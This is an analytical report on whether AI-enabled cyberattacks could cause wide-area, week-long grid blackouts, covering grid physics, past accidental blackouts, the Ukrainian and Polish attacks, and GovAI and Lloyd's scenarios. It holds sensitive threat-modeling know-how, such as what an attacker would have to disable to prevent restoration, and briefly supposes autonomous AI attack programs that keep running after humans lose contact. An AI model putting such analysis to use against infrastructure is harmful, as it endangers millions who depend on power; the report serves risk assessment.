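# AI-enabled cyberattacks and the chance of simultaneous, long-lasting power grid failure

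## What counts as a wide-area grid failure, and how are grids controlled?

An electric power grid carries electricity from power stations to customers through high-voltage transmission lines, substations and local distribution networks. Computers monitor and control most of it, so hackers can interfere with the supply. They have cut power to hundreds of thousands of customers for hours, notably in Ukraine, but no cyberattack has left a whole country without power for weeks. AI systems that can break into computers with little human help have raised the question of whether one eventually will.

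People fear a wide-area, long-duration outage, meaning that tens of millions of people lose power for a week or more. It is a multi-country outage if it affects at least two countries at the same time. Large blackouts in general are not rare. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the power engineer Keith Bell, who puts the average at one or two major outages somewhere in the world every year, with all kinds of power source and many interacting causes. Most of the failures an attacker could hope to trigger already happen by accident, and those accidents are the best guide to how such failures work.

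### Frequency and voltage

Grids store very little of the electricity they carry, so generators have to produce it at the moment customers use it. Operators schedule generation against a forecast of demand, and automatic controls make the small corrections. Frequency shows how well they are doing. In an alternating-current (AC) grid the current reverses direction in a steady rhythm, 60 full cycles a second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe and India, and the large conventional generators all turn in step with it. When demand exceeds supply, the spinning machines give up some of their energy of motion to cover the gap, and they slow down. When supply exceeds demand they speed up. To a first approximation

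$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0}{2H}\cdot\frac{P_{gen}-P_{load}}{S}$$

where *f*₀ is the normal frequency, *S* the total capacity of the machines, and *H* the number of seconds for which their stored energy of motion could carry full load. Take *H* = 4 seconds. A fully loaded 60 Hz grid that suddenly loses a tenth of its supply then begins to slow by 0.75 Hz every second, until generators with capacity to spare make up the difference.

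Grids can tolerate only a narrow range of frequencies, because a turbine that runs off-speed vibrates and can break its blades. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes the usual defence. At about 59.3 Hz, automatic equipment starts to cut off blocks of customers, which engineers call load shedding. At about 57.5 Hz, the generators disconnect to avoid damage. In the 2003 blackout, the frequency around Detroit at one point fell by 2 Hz a second. At that rate, a grid drops from 59.3 to 57.5 Hz in 0.9 seconds, so the defence has to be automatic.

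Frequency is the same across the whole connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place, so operators have to manage it locally. They do this with reactive power, the energy that moves in and out of the electric and magnetic fields around lines, motors and transformers without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power and lightly loaded lines produce it, so voltage tends to fall when the grid is heavily loaded and rise when it is lightly loaded. Low voltage can damage motors and lead to voltage collapse, while high voltage can break down insulation and cause arcs.

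### How a cascade grows

Protective relays protect grid equipment by measuring conditions at their own locations and opening circuit breakers when those conditions look dangerous. They don't need instructions from a control room. The most common kind on transmission lines divides voltage by current to get the line's apparent impedance, *Z* = *V*/*I*. A short circuit lowers the voltage and sharply raises the current, so *Z* falls and the relay disconnects ("trips") the line, sometimes within a tenth of a second.

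A badly overloaded line in a weakened grid also has low voltage and high current, so the relay responds as it would to a fault and trips the line. The power immediately shifts to the remaining paths, in proportions that depend on physics, not contracts. Those paths overload in turn, and their relays trip them. Generators disconnect to protect themselves from the swings, and the grid breaks into islands with too much or too little generation. This is called a cascading failure, and the Task Force concluded that no human intervention can stop one once it has started.

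Operators' central rule for preventing wide-area failures is the N-1 criterion. It requires them to run the grid so that it would survive the loss of any single line or generator, and to restore that condition within 30 minutes of a loss. The rule works well against accidental failures, which mostly affect one piece of equipment at a time. An attacker with access to several sites could make them fail together within that 30-minute window.

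In the 2003 blackout, the whole sequence happened without an attacker. FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, had let trees grow too close to its lines, and on the afternoon of 14 August three of its main lines touched them and tripped. At 16:05:57 another, the Sammis-Star line, tripped without a fault because its relay responded to the overload as it would to a distant short circuit. Seven minutes later, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The blackout covered an area of about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week, with districts taking turns without power.

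The automatic disconnections that spread this blackout also limited its length, because a generator that trips in time is undamaged and operators can use it to restore the grid the same evening. An attacker who wants a long outage has to get around this protection.

### The control room and its computers

Above the relays, a layer of computers monitors the whole system. A utility has ordinary office information technology (IT) for tasks such as email and billing, and separate operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The sensors, controllers and operator screens that together run one plant, substation or grid are called an industrial control system (ICS). Its lowest level often consists of programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small rugged computers that switch or adjust equipment directly. For example, a PLC at a power station might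 read a water-level sensor many times a second and adjust a valve in response. Measurements go up to the control room, where operators monitor their area, receive alarms, and can open a breaker hundreds of kilometres away. An intruder in the office network can steal documents and stop invoices from going out, but normally has to reach the OT to switch off the power on purpose.

Events in FirstEnergy's control room help show how much the computers matter. Its alarm software stalled most of an hour before the first line touched a tree. The server that ran the software failed at 14:41 and the backup at 14:54. Automatic pages alerted the company's IT staff, who worked on the servers but did not tell the operators. For over an hour, the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong, and they discounted telephone calls from neighbouring utilities that contradicted their screens.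 The Task Force estimated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped might have prevented the cascade.

A software fault in OT therefore helped to black out a region of 50 million people, but it was not the only cause. The relays and generators kept working without the alarms, and if FirstEnergy had trimmed its trees, the alarm failure would probably not have led to a blackout. I would not put much weight on this case as a model for an attack, except for the point that blinding the operators helps an attacker most when the grid is already in trouble.

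### Why blackouts stop at some borders

A synchronous area is a group of grids that run in step at one frequency, and its boundaries have little to do with political borders. North America has one in the east, including much of eastern Canada, one in the west and one covering most of Texas. Most of continental Europe forms another. Within a synchronous area, AC lines carry disturbances across national borders as easily as within a country.

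Two areas are connected only by direct-current (DC) ties. Converter stations at each end turn AC into DC and back again, and they can hold the flow at a chosen level even when the frequency on one side is swinging wildly, so a cascade cannot pass through them. In 2003 Ontario and much of New York went dark, but Québec, whose ties to its neighbours are almost all DC, stayed on apart from a small district with a direct AC connection to Ontario. However, DC ties of this kind give no instant help when a neighbour loses a power station. A country can also lose the imports it was receiving over the tie, which may leave it short of power, but operators can manage a shortage by rationing.

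India had both kinds of boundary in 2012. Its northern grid failed at 02:35 on 30 July and was not fully restored until 16:00, according to Modern Power Systems' *Indian blackouts inter-regional links to blame*, which attributes the blackouts to the connections between regions. CAG's *Report No. 18 of 2014* (2014), by India's state auditor, records a near miss the day before. At 13:00 on 31 July the northern grid failed again and took the eastern and north-eastern grids with it. Power Line's *Grid Shock of 2012* (2012) counts 21 states and over 600 million people affected, by far the most of the three blackouts described here. That figure appears to be the population of the affected states, and so overstates the number who lost supply. Part of Kolkata, for example, separated from the failing grid and kept about 900 MW of its demand supplied.

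The southern grid did not collapse, and the *Report on the Grid Disturbances on 30th July and 31st July 2012* (2012) explains that it had only asynchronous links to the rest. The western grid also stayed up, even though it was synchronized with the three that collapsed. A shared frequency makes it possible for a blackout to spread across a whole area, but whether it does depends on where the lines disconnect and how well generation matches demand in each separated section.

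### Spain and Portugal, 2025, and the problem of restarting

On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within half a minute. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, attributes the collapse to several causes. Voltage in Spain had been unsteady since mid-morning. Around noon, the French and Spanish operators damped a series of power oscillations, but their measures left lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Spanish rules required many wind and solar plants to run in a mode that did not respond to voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Operators connected some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, by hand but did not have time to connect the rest.

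At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped on high voltage, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Within about twenty seconds, plants producing a further 1,655 MW had also disconnected. Each loss reduced the absorption of reactive power, which raised the voltage and tripped more plants. Automatic load shedding started, but it was designed for a shortage of power. Disconnecting customers does not lower a high voltage, because their equipment also absorbs reactive power. By 12:33:24 the whole Iberian system had blacked out, according to ENTSO-E's chronology (2025).

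Nearly 60 million people live on the Iberian Peninsula. A small corner of France also lost power briefly, but the rest of the continent was unaffected because relays had cut the AC lines at the French border three seconds earlier. Damian Cortinas, the chair of ENTSO-E's board, said that nothing in the panel's earlier factual findings pointed to a cyberattack (The Sun, *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*, 2025).

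Restarting a dead grid is difficult because most power stations need electricity to run the pumps, fans and controls that start them. A few stations, often hydroelectric, can start without an outside supply, which is called a black start. Operators use such a station to energise a stretch of line, connect customers in small blocks to keep the frequency stable, and start other power stations. They eventually join the separately powered areas, called islands, into one grid.

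*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) describes how Spain restored power using both its own black-start plants and its neighbours' grids. It had a live line from France eleven minutes after the collapse and one from Morocco twenty minutes after that. Portugal's only neighbour, Spain, was also blacked out, so Portugal had to begin with its own two black-start plants. Both failed at first and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26. The first line from Spain was restored at 18:36 and sped up the recovery. According to ENTSO-E, Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at around 04:00. According to UKERC, the last supplies returned after about 17 hours. If France had also been blacked out, Spain would have lost its quickest source of help, which is why simultaneous failures in several countries are worse than the same failures one after another.

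### Large, long, and in several countries

A blackout's size, its duration and whether it hits several places at once are separate matters, though public debate tends to treat them as one. All three blackouts were large, in that each affected tens of millions of people, and the North American and Iberian ones each hit two countries at once. None was long. The 2003 North American blackout came closest, lasting four days in the worst-hit parts of the United States, but even during Ontario's rolling blackouts people had power part of the time.

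The physics of a shared grid and a run of ordinary mistakes can make a blackout large and spread it across borders, but in none of these cases did they make it last long. The Iberian blackout totaled at most about 1 billion person-hours of lost power (the number of people affected multiplied by the hours they went without), and that assumes everyone waited as long as the last customer. The same population without power for a week would reach 10 billion. An attacker who triggered a cascade as bad as Iberia's would cause a historic blackout, but to keep the power off, they would also have to damage or disable what operators need for the restart, which is a separate task.

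A single trigger may be enough to meet the multi-country threshold if the countries are in the same synchronous area. Countries in different areas can lose power at the same time only if something disrupts each area separately, whether through several coordinated attacks or one weakness that their equipment shares.

### What "AI-enabled" can mean

The phrase "AI-enabled cyberattack" covers at least three degrees of AI involvement. AI may advise a human attacker who runs the operation, for example by helping with an unfamiliar controller's manual or a piece of code. It may carry out most of the steps while a person chooses the target and the aim and steps in at a few decisions. Or it may act alone, with nobody directing the steps. An AI that acts alone may also spread by copying itself from computer to computer, which makes it a kind of worm.

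Each would change the danger differently. Advice mainly helps people who lack some expertise. An AI that does most of the work could let a small team run many intrusions at once, which is directly relevant to the risk of outages in several countries. An AI that acts alone might continue after the people who launched it had lost contact or changed their minds. People can still release an autonomous program deliberately, so we can't infer who wanted an attack from the fact that it ran autonomously.

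## What have cyberattacks run by people done to power systems, and why so little?

So far, only a handful of cyberattacks are publicly known to have cut off electricity, and people directed them. The best documented were in Ukraine, where investigators have traced three attacks to the same group of hackers.

### Ukraine, 2015 to 2022

On 23 December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at substations belonging to three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to the *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) by CyOTE, a US programme on operational technology security. Most of them had it back in under six hours (Kessler, *Lessons Learned from the Power Outage in Ukraine*, 2016). SANS, a training company, and E-ISAC, an industry information centre, reported in a joint analysis that Ukrainian officials soon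 blamed Russia's security services. Researchers now attribute the attack to Sandworm, a hacking group within the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), which draws on interviews in Ukraine, the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer reconstructs how the hackers prepared. They sent their first deceptive emails to the companies' staff in May 2014, 19 months before the blackout. Somebody opened an attachment, which let the hackers into the office network. They took about five months to reach the systems that control equipment and another 14 to learn how to use them. All the companies found signs of the intrusion months before the blackout, but none acted on them.

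On the day of the attack, the hackers typed in the commands by hand and flooded the companies' telephone lines with calls. Ninety minutes later, they erased data on the computers they had used to delay the recovery, but the delay was short because staff switched the substations to manual control. Maschmeyer puts the number of substations at about 30, while CyOTE puts it at more than 50. The lost supply was about 0.015 percent of Ukraine's daily electricity use.

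Sandworm attacked again a year later. Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, its software switched off a substation near Kyiv owned by Ukrenergo, the national transmission company, and cut 202.9 MW of supply. The hackers had spent that year on software that could in theory have done far more, including disabling protective relays so that equipment suffered lasting damage. The security company Dragos thought that a coordinated attack of this kind on several sites might cause a few days of outages. But the hackers had misunderstood how the relays read network addresses, and the attempt to disable them failed. Ukrenergo's staff, who had learned from the 2015 attack, switched to manual control at once and restored full power in 75 minutes.

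The next outage came during the full-scale war. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes an intrusion that began in June 2022 or earlier. On 10 October, the day Russia began several days of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure, Sandworm probably used the victim's own control software to open breakers. Two days later the hackers erased data in the victim's office network but left the control system alone, which may mean that separate teams failed to coordinate. Investigators at the security company Mandiant think the OT part of the attack took as little as two months to develop. The Record's *Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes* (2023) calls the outage temporary. Nobody has published how many customers it affected, how long it lasted or how power returned.

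### Hidden access in the United States

A list of outages leaves out intruders who have not yet tried to cause one. Since 2023, Microsoft and the US government have reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state, has broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. China denies any involvement. In February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with the FBI, the National Security Agency and allied agencies, warned that the group had had access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Its choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage, and the agencies concluded that it was pre-positioning, meaning gaining and keeping hidden access for possible later sabotage.

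The intruders stayed in the network of a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days. Dragos, which investigated, found that they had looked for information on operating procedures and the grid's layout. No customers lost power there or at any other known victim.

Volt Typhoon is good evidence that attackers can be patient and gain wide access. It is weaker evidence that they could cause a long blackout, because most of the access the agencies described was to office IT. In the 2015 attack, most of the preparation went into moving from office IT into the OT and learning to use it.

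### Poland, Caracas and Britain

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a large combined heat and power (CHP) plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson. At the farms, the hackers damaged the controllers that link each site to its distribution company. The companies lost remote control of the sites, but the turbines and panels kept generating electricity. CERT Polska's analysis indicates that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

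Intruders had been inside the large CHP plant's network since March 2025, about nine months before the attack, though CERT Polska could not fully confirm that they were the same people who carried it out. Security software blocked the program that the attackers released to erase the plant's data.

Some months later, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that hackers had also attacked a smaller CHP plant in December, stopping its steam turbine and water treatment system. Until then, the attack on the plants had looked purely digital. The smaller plant heats the homes of 50,000 people, but its operators reacted quickly, so it was down only briefly and nobody lost heating. Investigators needed more than three months to work out how the hackers had got in. They traced the route partly to a configuration mistake that is common in Poland and,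 they believe, abroad.

Investigators disagree about who carried out the attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blames a group linked to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos blame a different group with moderate confidence. Rescana's *CERT Polska Report* identifies that second group as Sandworm.

Five days after the Polish attacks, parts of Caracas lost power as US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump credited "a certain expertise that we have". US officials said this was hacking, according to a New York Times report cited in SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. They also said the hackers restored power within minutes, according to SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro's capture substantiated*, but areas near the military base where US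 forces seized Maduro had no power for up to three days. However, Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* cites videos, photographs and local accounts of heavy physical damage to at least three substations. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes "fundamental ambiguity" about what the hackers contributed. The three-day outages are the longest in any of these cases, but physical damage is at least as likely as hacking to have caused them.

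In the most recent case, a cyberattack shut down a small British power plant for four days in July 2026. The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) quotes the government as saying that the wider energy system was never at risk. The Telegraph, which broke the story, blamed hackers affiliated with the Iranian regime. The government has confirmed the incident but has not formally blamed anyone, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*. The public still does not know what type of plant it was, which devices the hackers reached or how long they spent preparing.

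### The outages in person-hours

Utilities count customers, usually households or businesses with one meter each. The table's totals are based on 2.5 people per customer, with everyone counted as being without power until the last customer was reconnected, so they are high estimates. The Kyiv figure uses Maschmeyer's estimate that the lost supply would have served about 600,000 Ukrainian households. The table includes the 2025 Iberian blackout for scale.

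| Event | Who lost power | For how long | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, December 2015 | about 225,000 customers | up to 6 hours | 3.4 million |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | up to 600,000 households | 75 minutes | 1.9 million |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Poland, December 2025 | no known customers | – | 0 |
| Caracas, January 2026 | unknown | minutes for most; up to 3 days near the base | unknown, and part of the cause is disputed |
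| Britain, July 2026 | no known customers | – | 0 |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 (accident) | nearly 60 million people | up to 17 hours | 1 billion |

The Iberian accident was about 300 times as large as the largest cyberattack with published figures. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* compares the same attacks with a blackout that does $100 billion of economic damage. Such a blackout would have to last roughly a week and affect about 100 million people, which GovAI estimates is roughly 10,000 times larger than any grid cyberattack so far. The ratio is similar using the table's figures, since 100 million people without power for a week is 17 billion person-hours, or 5,000 times the 2015 attack.

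The British plant adds nothing to the total, even though it was off for four days, because a grid run to the N-1 criterion can lose a far larger generator without a blackout. To black out customers, an attacker has to take out many generators at once or attack the lines and substations that serve those customers, and the attackers who targeted Ukraine chose substations.

There are too few cases to put a tight limit on the chance of a much larger attack. They are more useful for working out what has kept the effects small, which matters because AI would remove only some of the possible obstacles.

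### Learning how each site works

A hacker who reaches a substation's control screens still has to learn which command opens which breaker and how the protective equipment will respond. Perhaps attacks have had small effects because each target takes months of study by people with rare skills, and a team can study only a few targets at a time.

Sandworm's first two attacks fit this well. For the 2015 attack, the group spent fourteen of its nineteen months of preparation learning to use control systems it could already reach. In 2016, it had two and a half years of experience with Ukrainian grids but still failed because of a detail in how one type of device reads an address. A Ukrainian security expert told Maschmeyer that the hackers were "just people" who had made mistakes in earlier operations too.

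The later attacks fit less well. In 2022 the hackers used functions built into the victim's control software instead of writing an elaborate program, and Proska and colleagues think the hackers could quickly do the same with other manufacturers' systems. In Poland, hackers damaged equipment at about 30 sites in a day, automating at least some of the steps. The sites used a few common models of controller, many of them with the manufacturer's default passwords, so what the hackers learned at one site would have worked at the next.

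Between 2015 and 2025, preparation became quicker and the number of sites hit in one attack did not fall, but the known harm to customers did not grow. It should have grown if engineering knowledge had been the only obstacle. Part of the reason it didn't is that breaking a device takes much less understanding than making a grid fail. The hackers in the Polish attack needed only to ruin the controllers. To cause a blackout, they would have had to know which farms mattered at that hour, how the rest of the grid would compensate, and what else to attack to stop it from compensating.

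If this explanation is right and skilled labour becomes plentiful, an attacker could study hundreds of sites at once, and the number of sites per attack should rise roughly in line with the labour available. There are early signs that expertise is becoming easier to obtain. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) cites security specialists who say that hackers once had to obtain a specialised device or pore over its manuals before they could attack it, and that AI now reduces the time and skill this takes. GovAI found no single narrow technical bottleneck to a catastrophic attack. It expects the main constraint to be the capacity to coordinate many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets, which is also a form of labour, though a harder one than reading manuals.

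But some of the preparation requires time or equipment rather than labour. An intruder has to wait for a cold spell to see how a control room operates during one, and often has to wait for somebody to open a malicious email. Testing whether a command damages a transformer requires a transformer or a very good simulation of one. Cheap labour would shorten a 19-month preparation considerably, but probably not to a day.

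### The subversive trilemma

Maschmeyer explains the record differently. He treats hacking as a form of subversion, in which the attacker secretly exploits weaknesses in a system that someone else designed and owns, and turns the system against its owner. Subversion costs less than bombing, and the attacker can deny it, but it works only until the victim notices and can throw the intruder out.

He measures such operations by three properties. Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effect. Intensity combines how severely each target suffers with how many targets there are. Control covers both the attacker's hold on the system and their ability to limit the consequences to what they intended. Improving one property tends to reduce the other two, which he calls the subversive trilemma. Attackers who hurry do less reconnaissance and make more mistakes. If they target more systems,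 more people have a chance to discover the intrusion. If they want precise effects, they have to study longer and limit the spread. He concludes that most operations are therefore too slow, too weak or too unreliable to achieve much politically.

His evidence is five Russian-linked operations against Ukraine. The first, against the election commission in 2014, took two or three months to prepare, and officials used backups to undo the damage before voting began. The two attacks on the grid were slow to prepare, and their effects were brief. NotPetya, a worm that spread through Ukrainian companies in 2017, took only six months to prepare and disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine, at a cost of about 0.5 percent of the country's GDP. But it escaped to 65 countries, including Russia, and led to American sanctions. Its successor, BadRabbit, had tighter controls on its spread, took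 twelve months to prepare, and hit about 200 targets.

The pattern is suggestive, but the grid cases support it less firmly than Maschmeyer implies. He puts the preparation for the 2016 attack at 31 months, but that includes the 19 months spent preparing the 2015 attack. Counted from the 2015 blackout, the 2016 attack took twelve months, so it was faster as well as more ambitious. He also rates it as more intense because of what its software might have done, although it caused fewer person-hours of lost power. His sample of five operations is also small for a claim about three correlated variables, and one group carried out four of them against one country.

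The October 2022 attack, which came after his article, supports one of his hypotheses, that faster operations would lose intensity and control. None of his five cases had tested it. Sandworm built its attack on OT in perhaps two months, and Proska and colleagues observe that it did fewer separate kinds of damage than the attacks of 2015 and 2016. They attribute this to the faster pace of wartime operations.

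The strongest criticism has come from Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022), he accepts that the trade-offs are real and thinks they also apply to most military operations. He objects that Maschmeyer examined attacks one at a time. A single intrusion into a widely used product can open thousands of organisations at once. When Russian hackers compromised the software company SolarWinds, they gained access to 18,000 organisations and exploited more than a hundred. Many small attacks can also add up. Healey expected AI to help attackers more than defenders, because only a few organisations could afford AI-driven defences. He also thought states might have been holding back.

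In *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) argued that a larger attack is not necessarily more useful. Larger attacks are more likely to get out of control, and he questioned what goal a state would serve by taking down the internet, apart from mayhem. He argued that new technology might change how much each trade-off matters but was unlikely to remove the trade-offs, because they arise from secret exploitation itself.

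That answer works well for states with political goals, but it doesn't settle the danger of a long blackout, because an attacker who wants mayhem loses nothing when an attack spreads too far. NotPetya was both quick and intense because its makers gave up control over where it went. An attacker who wants a long blackout would still have to make the breakers open on command and keep a hold on the system long enough to matter. The 2016 attack failed at this, and it would have failed even if the attackers had been indifferent to the consequences.

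*The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers have had to trade off speed, intensity and control because analysts can study targets only so fast, operators can write attack code only so fast, and one team can run only so many campaigns. If AI raises all of these limits together, as the paper suggests it could, an attacker could have more speed, intensity and control at once. The paper's lead authors work at companies that build or study offensive AI. Their argument about labour is plausible, but attackers also face a risk of discovery, which does not come from a shortage of labour and grows with every site.

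Suppose that each site has a probability *p* of noticing the intruder in time and warning the others, and that the sites notice independently. The chance that an attack on *n* sites stays secret is then

$$P_{secret} = (1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 5 percent, an attack on 50 sites has an 8 percent chance of staying secret. If faster work shortens the intruder's stay and cuts *p* to 1 percent, that chance rises to 61 percent, but for 500 sites it is still less than 1 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how both sides could be partly right. Cheap labour would let an attacker strike many more sites than Sandworm did, though the need for secrecy would still limit the number. That limit depends heavily on how defenders respond, since all three distributors noticed the intruders in 2015 and still did not stop the attack.

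### Restoring power by hand

The simplest explanation for the short outages is that people went to the substations and switched the power back on. The hackers in 2015 had opened breakers, a normal operation, without destroying them. Once staff stopped using the computers, the hackers could no longer interfere. Staff restored power the same way in 2016, but faster. Operators also acted quickly at the second Polish CHP plant, which limited the damage there.

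This explanation accounts for the short outages, while the other two mainly concern how many places a team can attack and how well. It depends on conditions that do not hold everywhere. Maschmeyer describes the Ukrainian facilities as Soviet-era plants, with manual controls that still worked and staff who knew how to use them. Companies ran the Polish substations remotely, normally with nobody on site. The British plant stayed shut for four days. The reason is unknown, so it is unclear whether its operators could have restarted it sooner by hand.

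Bahrami and colleagues suggest comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. They argue that if AI lets an attacker strike again before defenders finish repairs, reversible damage becomes effectively permanent. This could happen to a company that keeps reconnecting its computers before it has removed the intruder. The danger is much smaller for a company that can keep running by hand, because a hacker cannot reach a switch that no computer operates.

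A rough calculation shows what cheap labour would change. If a utility has lost *n* substations, has *c* crews, and each crew needs *t* hours for a site, including travel, the last customers wait about

$$T \approx \frac{n\,t}{c}$$

If six crews restore 18 substations and each site takes two hours, the work takes six hours, which is close to what happened in 2015. An attacker with ten times the labour could do the same to ten utilities and cut power to ten times as many customers, but each utility has its own crews, so the outages would still last about six hours. For them to last a week, the attacker would have to open breakers at about 500 substations in each utility's area, or make each of the 18 sites take 56 hours to restore.

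If the effects have been small mainly because operators can restore power manually, cheap labour for attackers would mostly make outages wider and more frequent, and would lengthen them much less. A large enough attack could still cause a long outage. The calculation assumes that the equipment still works and that crews can draw power from a live grid nearby, as they could in Ukraine.

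## What would it take to leave a whole region without power for a week?

For a blackout to last a week, attackers would probably have to break equipment across a wide area or leave repair crews with no live grid nearby. Matthew van der Merwe examined what that would involve in the United States in a July 2026 report for the *Threat Modeling* series from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). He started from $100 billion of economic damage and worked out what kind of blackout would cause it.

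### From dollars to person-hours

The answer, 100 million people without power for a week, comes to 16.8 billion person-hours, so each person-hour would cost about $6. The US economy produces roughly $10 per resident per hour, day and night. At $6, the blacked-out area would lose more than half of its output, which seems reasonable if some businesses have generators and others catch up later.

Real blackouts have cost about as much. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) reports that the 2003 North American blackout left 50 million people without power for at least 29 hours and cost under $10 billion. That is less than $7 per person-hour, or about $12 in today's prices. The early estimates he cites for the Iberian blackout range from tens of millions of euros to €4.5 billion, and the highest works out at around €4.50 per person-hour.

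None of these blackouts lasted a week, so the rate could be wrong for one that did. Costs per hour might fall as people adapted, or rise as food, fuel and medicine ran out. The figure of 100 million people is therefore accurate only to within a factor of about two.

GovAI's estimate that its scenario is four orders of magnitude larger than past attacks depends less on such details. Johansmeyer counts 230,000 people, not customers, without power in Ukraine in 2015. That gives at most 1.4 million person-hours without power, which makes GovAI's scenario 12,000 times as large. Counting households instead makes it 5,000 times as large.

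A blackout much smaller than GovAI's scenario would still be a wide-area, long-duration outage. If 20 million people lost power for a week, the total would be 3.4 billion person-hours, a fifth of that scenario, and the cost would be about $20 billion at the same rate. GovAI considers a $10 billion attack qualitatively easier than a $100 billion one. One reason may be that a shorter outage can also cause $10 billion of damage. Cutting power to 100 million people for 17 hours would cause about as much damage as cutting it to 10 million for a week, and would be a larger version of what happened in Iberia by accident.

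### The insurers' version

*Business Blackout*, an earlier scenario published in 2015 by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, describes hackers cutting power to 93 million people in 15 US states and Washington, DC. According to Insurance Journal, the damage would total $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, including damaged equipment, lost sales and disrupted supply chains. Insurers would pay between $21.4 billion and $71.1 billion of the total.

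Fortune (2015) describes a scenario in which terrorists or a disgruntled insider disable 50 of the almost 700 generators in the north-eastern United States, and the power stays off for about four days. In the extreme version, they disable 100 generators. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the scenario plausible.

| Blackout | People | Duration | Person-hours | Cost | Cost per person-hour |
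|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | 50 million | 29 hours | 1.5 billion | under $10 billion | under $7 |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | nearly 60 million | up to 17 hours | 1 billion | up to €4.5 billion | about €4.50 |
| Lloyd's scenario, milder version | 93 million | about 4 days | 8.9 billion | $243 billion | $27 |
| GovAI's scenario | 100 million | 1 week | 16.8 billion | $100 billion | $6 |

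The Lloyd's blackout has about half as many person-hours without power as GovAI's but costs more than twice as much. Johansmeyer doubts the Lloyd's figure because the scenario affects fewer than twice as many people as the 2003 blackout but has more than 24 times the losses. His comparison leaves out how long people were without power. Measured in person-hours, the Lloyd's scenario is about six times as large as the 2003 blackout. Inflation between 2003 and 2015 explains a little more of the difference, but the Lloyd's estimate is still about three times what the 2003 losses would suggest. Supply-chain losses might explain some of that gap, since distant factories would eventually run out of parts, but GovAI's cost per person-hour is closer to that of past blackouts.

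The engineering is also doubtful. Losing 50 generators at once could start a cascade, because operators plan for the loss of one. But those 50 are only 7 percent of the 700 generators. Once operators had restarted the grid, the rest could supply most customers, and operators would ration power to manage the shortage. For 93 million people to go without power for four days, either the 50 generators must be much larger than average or something else must keep the undamaged ones from restarting.

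Johansmeyer doubts that hackers could cause an outage of a week or more, because people can usually reverse the effects of a cyberattack quickly. He cites a count of only 34 major blackouts worldwide between 1965 and 2015 that lasted more than 100 hours, most of them caused by natural disasters. In 2021, Hurricane Ida cut power to more than a million households in Louisiana, and nearly half still had none a week later. If all those households had lost power for the full week, the total would have been about 420 million person-hours, a fortieth of that in GovAI's scenario.

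Storms cause long blackouts by destroying equipment over a wide area. It is less clear how much damage of this kind hackers could do. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in 2019 that federal agencies had judged a cyberattack could cause widespread outages, but that their assessments were too limited to show how large the outages would be.

### Destroying equipment, or preventing recovery

GovAI analyses two ways attackers could cause a $100 billion blackout. They could physically damage critical grid equipment, or trigger a cascading blackout and then sustain it.

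No publicly known cyberattack has destroyed enough grid equipment to cause a long blackout, so Russia's bombing of Ukraine is the best guide to what such damage would do. Most strikes on the grid hit transmission facilities, particularly substations and their large transformers. Johansmeyer cites estimates that the strikes of late 2022 shut down 40 percent of the grid and that those in November left 4.5 million people without power. Much of the country then had rolling blackouts, which became less severe in early 2023.

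Rolling blackouts are much less harmful than a complete one of the same length. If a damaged grid can meet a fraction *f* of demand, and operators share out what there is, then *N* people over *T* hours lose

$$\text{person-hours} = N\,T\,(1-f)$$

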